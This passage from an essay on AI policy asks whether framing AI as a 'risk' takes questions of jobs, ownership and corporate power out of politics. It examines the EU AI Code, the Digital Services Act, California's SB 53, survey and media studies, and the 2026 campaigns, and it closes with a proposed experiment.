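There is also a good reason to leave job loss out of the Code. Appointed experts wrote it after long consultations with the companies it covers, and if they had set an acceptable level of unemployment, critics of depoliticization would have a much stronger complaint. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every car. An engine test is the wrong place to decide what should happen to coach drivers put out of work by cars. Leaving them out does no harm unless legislators then act as if the test had settled the matter.

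### How platforms defined their own risks

The EU had already tried this method on social media. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must assess whether its service spreads illegal content or harms fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public health, children, or mental well-being. It must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit, and publish the results with sensitive parts removed.

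The first reports came out in late 2024. CDT cites an early analysis that found platforms had focused on risks from what users post and neglected risks from the design of their own services, including their algorithms.

The description of a risk largely determines the remedy. A platform that has to assess its effect on "civic discourse", the law's term for public debate, could define the risk as false posts, report how many it removed and promise to hire more moderators. If it instead defines the risk as the kind of post its ranking system rewards, it may have to change that system, and people may then spend less time looking at advertisements.

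The legal scholar Rachel Griffin studied the Act in detail in *Governing Platforms Through Corporate Risk Management* (2025) and argues that its vague terms leave companies to settle such questions. People disagree politically about what good public debate is, but a compliance department has to write down an answer and will tend to choose one that suits the business. In earlier work, she warned that EU policy encourages people to see platforms as "benevolent stewards of the public interest".

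The vagueness has a justification, though. If the Commission defined harmful effects on public debate precisely, it would be deciding which political speech was acceptable. Leaving the definition to companies avoids that, but it gives the power to companies, which voters can't remove either. Publication helps somewhat, because researchers can compare different platforms' definitions.

The AI Code's glossary has the same problem on a smaller scale. It defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models, so a measure that every company neglects can't be best practice. Samwald and colleagues reduce the problem by often requiring the "state of the art", which has to go beyond best practice.

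### Checking the paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors came to check an organisation's system of controls more than the work itself, and how people then reshaped their work to make it easy to check. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he added that organisations had begun to manage risks to their own reputations, which gives staff a reason to make sure they can show they followed the procedure.

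The second draft of the Code included an indicator that fits Power's criticism almost exactly. It measured the percentage of commitments for which a company had written down a procedure, with a target of 100 per cent, which a company could have met with bad procedures. The chairs dropped all such indicators in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text requires companies to test the model itself, give independent evaluators free access to it in most cases, and send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Power's criticism therefore applies less to cyberattacks, for which there are tests, than to concentrated power, for which a company would have little to submit except a written argument.

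Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that lawmakers who treat harms as risks also take on "policy baggage" from the fields where regulators developed the method. Risk regulation is poorly suited to harms that nobody can quantify, and it gives the public few ways to take part. It also usually aims to repair a technology so that people can keep using it, which was Langdon Winner's complaint about the word "risk". But Kaminski thinks lawmakers neglect some of risk regulation's stronger tools, such as requiring companies to get a licence before they sell a product.

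In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), Fry traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when many politicians thought regulation had become a burden on industry. Fry also cites a list by the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin of what a regulator must do under any such approach: decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk to tolerate, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and assign resources accordingly. In European meat inspection, public authorities chose to protect consumers' health, and inspectors look for bacteria such as salmonella. Under the AI Code, the company does much of the assessing and sorting, and proposes how much risk to tolerate.

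Fry's main objection is that these steps involve value judgements that tend to favour people whose interests already count. The Code's list makes such a judgement by always treating help with a biological weapon as a systemic risk, while treating the loss of a hundred thousand jobs as one only if a company says so. Many people would defend that ranking, since a biological weapon could kill millions. But it is still a value judgement, and neither the experts who drafted the Code nor the companies that apply it have to answer to voters.

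### The Commission's picture of AI from 2019 to 2025

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (2026), Oleart and Flores Moleón looked for the assumptions behind such choices. They compared the AI Act and the Code with ethics guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group wrote in 2019, coding each text for features such as the future it describes, the risks it lists and the people it makes responsible. They used this coding to look for the sociotechnical imaginary behind the texts, in Jasanoff's sense of a shared vision of the future.

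Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU has turned debate about AI's purposes and inequalities into technical compliance. The EU's 2019 expert group included the well-being of society and the environment among its main criteria, gave citizens a role, and warned that ethics was not about ticking boxes. By contrast, the AI Act makes "providers and deployers" responsible and does not name the big technology companies, and the Code of Practice treats an AI system as trustworthy if it is easy to document. Oleart and Flores Moleón are especially scathing about the phrase "human-centric", because a chief executive and an underpaid data worker are both human, so a policy can centre on "humans" without favouring either.

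The comparison is a little unfair to the Code. The guidelines weren't binding, so their writers could be broad, and other scholars had dismissed them as "ethics washing" by industry. Oleart and Flores Moleón also say that the Code doesn't address AI's environmental impact, but it lists the environment among the same examples as concentration of power. The fault is instead that companies may set the environment aside.

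They also give too little weight to what the AI Act bans. It prohibits social scoring, and it forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Companies don't get to judge whether the risk of inferring those emotions is acceptable, because the European Parliament and the member states openly decided that it isn't, in a dispute about power at work. So a law that sorts AI by risk can still settle a political question when legislators choose to settle it themselves.

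In November 2025, after the Code appeared, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that Oleart and Flores Moleón say would weaken oversight under the AI Act and make it easier to train AI on personal data. In 2026 it proposed a "European Technological Sovereignty Package", as part of plans to triple the number of data centres and invest in very large ones. The Commission is therefore considering who owns Europe's computing power, but as a matter of industrial policy, separate from the rules on systemic risk.

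### What a required filing can do

The best reply to these critics is that democracies have often controlled companies by requiring them to file reports. After the gas leak at Bhopal, the US Congress passed a law in 1986 that made factories report the toxic chemicals they released. Officials published the figures, so newspapers could name the worst polluters in each area. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although part of the fall came from changes in how firms counted. The law worked without ordering any factory to pollute less. It helped that Congress, not the factories, decided what had to be counted.

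In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to assess risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission asked for the assessment, suspected that TikTok had not made a proper one, and opened proceedings on 22 April. It feared the rewards would be addictive, particularly for children, and threatened to suspend them. TikTok stopped the programme two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

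The Commission never had to prove that the app had addicted anyone. The duty to assess put the burden on TikTok, which is the opposite of what Winner feared from the language of risk. But the case was easy, because officials can quickly see that a document is missing and TikTok gave up only one small feature. Its main app, which also depends on holding people's attention, stayed on the market.

In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Temu, an online marketplace, had broken the Act, and it used the company's own risk assessment as evidence. The Commission said that the assessment, from October 2024, had relied on general information about the industry instead of details of Temu's marketplace. Test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics.

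Both cases depended on officials having something to compare with the company's account: the app itself in one and a basket of toys in the other. To check an AI company's assessment of concentrated power, an official would need figures on contracts, prices and the cost of switching supplier, which the Code doesn't require. For jobs, New York State took a small step in 2025, when it began asking employers who file mass-layoff notices whether AI or automation was a cause, but the answers still come from the employers themselves.

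The reply also depends on publication, because journalists and legislators can use only what they can read. AI companies may withhold from them most of the reports they send to the AI Office. Courts may be able to see more, since companies must keep their incident records for at least five years and some technical documents for ten.

### California's law and its public computers

California combined the two approaches in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The EU's drafters had removed a commitment on whistleblowers from their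 Code, leaving little more than examples of good practice on the subject.

SB 53 covers a narrow set of risks. It defines a catastrophic risk by mass casualties or very costly damage in a single incident, much as the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act did. Each company decides in its framework how to handle these risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own promises. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU could fine it $600 million.

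The same statute sets up a group to plan "CalCompute", a publicly owned computing cluster meant to let researchers and others work on AI without depending on the big companies' data centres. The group has seats for universities, labour organisations, consumer or ethics advocates, and AI experts. Legislators passed this policy about ownership alongside the safety rules.

| | AI Act and Code | Digital Services Act | SB 53 |
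|---|---|---|---|
| Who first sets the acceptable level | The company | The company | The company |
| What the public can read | A summary, where it helps to reduce risk | The assessment and the audit, with parts removed | The framework and a report on each new model, with parts removed |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |
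| Job loss | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Concentrated power | An example for companies to consider | Not named | A separate plan for public computing |

California's SB 53 is evidence that risk rules don't necessarily push ownership off the agenda, because it covers both company safety and CalCompute, a public computing cluster. But its safety duties have bound companies since the start of 2026, while its CalCompute section requires only a plan by 1 January 2027 and takes effect only if the legislature provides the money.

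## Has risk language in fact taken these questions out of politics?

California legislators put a plan for public computers into a safety law, so people who talk about AI's risks can also talk about ownership. But the critics' claim is about what usually happens, and it is true only if risk language makes people argue less about jobs, ownership and the AI race than they otherwise would. Researchers have tested parts of this claim with experiments, counts of news articles, literature reviews and surveys. These tests mostly concern warnings of extinction or worries about AI in general, not the phrase "structural risk", which probably few voters have heard.

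### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

A common complaint is that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in 2024 in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not sway participants. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

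In the two experiments that asked about AI's capabilities, the catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. In one result that supported the critics, people in the second experiment who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

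Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of news. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may not be typical. More seriously, Hoes and Gilardi's main results concern people's worries, and voters can keep worrying about their jobs while legislators hold hearings only about bioweapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

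*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out how much a critic would have to prove about institutions. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. The critic needs evidence that the talk caused the investment and that the investment caused the neglect. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and also made people worry about extinction. Anyone who thinks that warnings about risk made AI more political faces the same problem, because ChatGPT's success could explain that too.

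### What newspapers reported

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied 12,385 online articles about harm from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction warnings of 2023. They used GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories, and checked samples by hand. In the United States, socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common category, mentioned in 37.3 per cent of articles. Only 20 per cent mentioned failures or dangers of AI systems themselves, the category that includes loss of control. The same researchers' *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 27 countries and sorts the harms differently. In that study, existential risks came fifth out of six categories.

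So newspapers did not neglect economic harm in favour of extinction. But the socioeconomic category combines inequality, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage, so an article about a data centre's water use falls in the same category as one about monopoly. Allaham and colleagues also collected only 17.5 per cent of the articles they looked for in the six countries, partly because of paywalls.

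They also looked for political conflict in the American coverage. Following earlier political scientists, they say an issue becomes politicized when people take opposing positions on it, the media cover it heavily and the public cares about it. The partisan wording they found was mostly about speech. Right-wing outlets warned that officials might use AI to "push a leftist agenda", and left-wing outlets warned that it might help far-right conspiracy theories spread. Right-wing outlets mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harms in 25.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 40.2 per cent for right-of-centre outlets. Readers of the most partisan outlets could therefore find arguments about AI's political bias more easily than arguments about who owns AI.

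An article can also mention an economic harm and treat it as unavoidable. In *Less hype, more drama*, researchers from Manchester and Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from 2020 to 2023. They found a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI's impact is certain but its course is not. This is part of what the critics describe, but the same newspapers also reported power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens.

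The sense of inevitability may not have come from risk language. Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 analysis of six British news outlets, found that most AI articles were shaped by industry concerns and that more of their sources came from industry than from any other group. Coverage presented AI mainly as a private commercial matter and played down what public action could do. The analysis appeared five years before the best-known extinction warnings, so company publicity may have done more than talk of risk to keep AI out of politics.

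### What researchers leave out

Academic writing gives the critics better evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233. After they removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, 81 peer-reviewed papers remained, and at least two of the researchers read each one. They asked which material, institutional and economic conditions the papers presented as necessary for AI to escape human control.

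Almost none of the papers discussed such conditions. Most treated AI as an agent whose abilities simply keep growing, without addressing who pays for the chips or decides to build the next model. Only one explicitly examined the power and strategic interests of big technology companies, by comparing an out-of-control AI with capitalism. These papers would do badly on two of the four checks for depoliticization, because they leave out the people who make the decisions and make the outcome seem to happen by itself.

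The way Bareis and colleagues chose the papers makes this result less surprising. They searched for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so a paper on AI monopolies that used none of these terms would not appear. They also excluded anything that was not peer reviewed, although much of the field's work appears in reports, preprints and blog posts. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses the economy and the state at length, came out after their search. The review is good evidence that scholars who write about extinction seldom write about company power, but it does not show that they would have written about it if nobody had mentioned extinction.

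Other scholars do write about injustice, but the two groups seldom discuss each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, using an AI model to score how far each dealt with the other field. The study classed 95.4 per cent as not engaging with the other field, and only 59 papers as trying to connect the two fields' concerns. Ethics research had long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety research mostly tried to anticipate dangers from AI's capabilities. A government that asks only safety researchers for advice will therefore hear less about injustice, which it can remedy by consulting more people.

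### What experts and voters think

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treated both power and the AI race as serious risks. In late 2025 they rated 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, and could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They put power centralization among the five most severe risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics, the survey's name for the race, tied for the highest average rating, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

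The experts then rated the same risks on the assumption that governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce them. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell below 10 per cent for the race, but stayed above 10 per cent for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. So they expected such steps to leave a substantial danger from the problems that critics say belong in politics.

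The figures are less precise than they look. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Losses from unemployment could reach that sum quite easily, since it is only about a third of one per cent of annual US output. The study put "authoritarian lock-in" in the same class as a million deaths, though its organisers admit that it might belong with a far higher number of deaths.

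The experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable. This counts against the idea that people who think in terms of risk see nobody as responsible. But "governments" is a broad category, and the survey asked who should deal with a harm, not whose decisions caused it.

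Voters are more worried than experts and want to go more slowly. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers on 18 risks. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think political and economic harms likely, whereas the experts linked these less closely. Voters therefore seem to connect the dangers without critics' help. But more than half of both groups wanted international bodies and non-profits to manage the risks, and voters were warier of national governments than the experts were. Many voters would apparently like these decisions to be further from electoral control. The expert sample is weak because only 120 of the 8,000 people invited agreed to take part.

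In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who thought AI very risky were more likely to support regulating it, whereas their political ideology and trust in government made no difference. Mouffe might see the lack of a left-right divide as a bad sign, because a consensus on having rules can hide disagreement about who pays for them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compared people who see AI mainly as a risk with people who see it mainly as an opportunity. Ideology and emotion were more closely tied to the views of those who saw a risk, while the others reasoned more like technocrats. Critics of risk language would predict nearly the opposite, although neither survey can show whether seeing AI as a risk changes people's politics or their politics changes how they see AI.

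### Worries about jobs that stay private

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which of each four was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, and people also chose those about inequality as the least compelling more often than as the most. Messages about jobs worked better when they described a risk than when they told a story or appealed to consensus.

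This is awkward for critics who want campaigners to talk about inequality instead of risk. But the test measured which messages people preferred, without requiring them to sign or join anything. Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want stronger rules against catastrophic AI and hope that worries about jobs and children will help secure those rules. If a campaign uses job loss to win votes for testing AI for bioweapons risks, workers who lose their jobs may still have no remedy.

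More troublingly, people in their focus groups cared a great deal about AI and jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Hay would call this depoliticization, because a question that public policy could address has stayed in the private sphere. Nobody in the study traced that attitude to risk language. Most American employees have no union, and people were blaming themselves for losing work long before anyone warned about AI.

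### The campaigns of 2026

By 2026 Americans were arguing about AI in elections, town meetings and courts. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of the 1,690 adults polled in June supported a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Verasight, a polling company, published the poll itself and names no outside client.

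Verasight randomly showed each respondent one of two versions of the question. When the question named Senator Sanders as the proposal's author, support fell to 64 per cent overall, and from 59 to 48 per cent among Republicans. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* adds that strong support rose slightly. The results from both versions probably overstate how much support would survive a campaign, since neither version described any costs or gave an argument against the plan. In the same poll, 89 per cent wanted companies to publish their safety tests, and 81 per cent wanted the government to be able to block a risky system. Many respondents must therefore have supported both safety rules and public ownership.

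The most visible dispute was over data centres, and it led New York and several cities to halt construction. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) reports that residents complained about energy prices, land, pollution and how few jobs the buildings bring. Opposition seemed fiercest in poorer communities. In Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, officials voted against a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement, and construction went ahead, so it was a lawsuit rather than risk language that took the decision away from elected officials.

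Schneier and Sanders worry that the fight over buildings hides a larger one about corporate power. They also describe a Democratic congressional primary in New York in which groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions for and against "AI safety". Like Luccioni and LaCroix, they think such debates advertise the companies' products. They are applying the charge of depoliticization to an actual election, but they don't count speeches or advertisements to show that other subjects got less attention. They also use the language of risk themselves, calling concentrated wealth and power the "greatest existential risk" facing society.

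The campaign that went furthest began with warnings from the industry. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Even if the leaders meant those statements as advertising, the plaintiffs are now using them as evidence against the companies.

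| Campaign | What it says about risk | What it says about who gains, pays or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to data centres | Pollution and pressure on energy supplies | Developers profit while residents pay more and get few jobs |
| Senator Sanders's fund | The public could block decisions that hurt citizens | Wealth built on humanity's knowledge should benefit everyone |
| Spending on "AI safety" in primaries | People may use AI to cause catastrophic harm | Little, beyond whether states or Washington should make the rules |
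| The November lawsuit | Advanced AI could threaten humanity | Named companies are competing unfairly and should stop |

Most of these campaigns talk about both risk and who gets what. Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, writes mostly about wealth, but he also presents public votes on company boards as protection from harm. Residents who oppose a data centre may start with concerns about the electricity grid, then ask why a company that pays so little gets so much. Only the spending on "AI safety" fits the critics' description well, and the companies' allies paid for much of it.

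### Three ways to read the evidence

The strongest evidence that risk language depoliticized these questions concerns specialists. Scholars of extinction rarely discuss company power, and the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice left job loss off its lists of risks. But the drafters had other reasons for leaving it out, and the scholars may have been interested in something else.

Warnings of risk may instead have politicized AI. The lawsuit could hardly have taken the form it did if company leaders had never warned of catastrophe, and people who see AI as risky are more supportive of government action. But AI also became much more capable and widespread in these years, so people might have organised against it no matter how anyone described the danger.

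The language may also have made little difference. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe barely changed how people felt about present harms, and the residents who fought data centres were responding to electricity bills and building plans. This seems the most likely reading for the general public, though the lawsuit is a clear exception. Whether the language affected officials and researchers is still an open question, because nobody has measured what they would have worked on otherwise.

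### A study that could settle more of it

A better experiment would describe one event in several ways. Suppose a bank is likely to replace 1,500 call-centre workers with AI next year. Researchers could give each participant one of six short texts that differ only in whom they present as acting and whether they use the word "risk".

| Who acts | Neutral wording | Risk wording |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | There is an 80 per cent chance that competition will replace 1,500 workers with AI. | There is an 80 per cent risk that competition will replace 1,500 workers with AI. |
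| The board | There is an 80 per cent chance that the bank's board will replace 1,500 workers with AI. | There is an 80 per cent risk that the bank's board will replace 1,500 workers with AI. |
| Both | There is an 80 per cent chance that the board, under pressure from competitors, will replace 1,500 workers with AI. | There is an 80 per cent risk that the board, under pressure from competitors, will replace 1,500 workers with AI. |

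Every text gives the same probability of job losses, because the word "risk" might otherwise make them sound less certain. Participants would then say who is responsible, whether anyone could prevent the job losses, and whether the bank, a regulator, the legislature or the workers should decide. They would also choose remedies from a list that runs from retraining to a tax on the savings and a share of the profits. These questions follow the four checks. Finally, each participant would get a real chance to write to a legislator, because expressing concern in a survey takes little effort.

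If the critics are right, people who read about competition will blame fewer people and choose milder remedies than people who read about the board, and the word "risk" will make readers more eager to leave the matter to regulators. If the defenders are right, people who read about both will hold the board responsible and also want legislators to address the competitive pressure. If answers barely differ between the groups, the wording matters less than either side thinks.

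The experiment would need about 1,560 readers for each text, or roughly 9,400 for all six, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 50 per cent of one text's readers and 45 per cent of another's want the legislature to decide. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

To learn what happens inside institutions, which survey experiments cannot show, researchers could record who testified at every legislative hearing on AI since 2020 and how much time went to jobs, ownership and catastrophe. They could compare legislatures in countries where the extinction warnings of 2023 got heavy coverage with those in countries where the warnings got little. All of these countries had ChatGPT, so its arrival alone would not explain a difference. If hearings about jobs became rarer only where the warnings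 were prominent, the critics would have the evidence they now lack.
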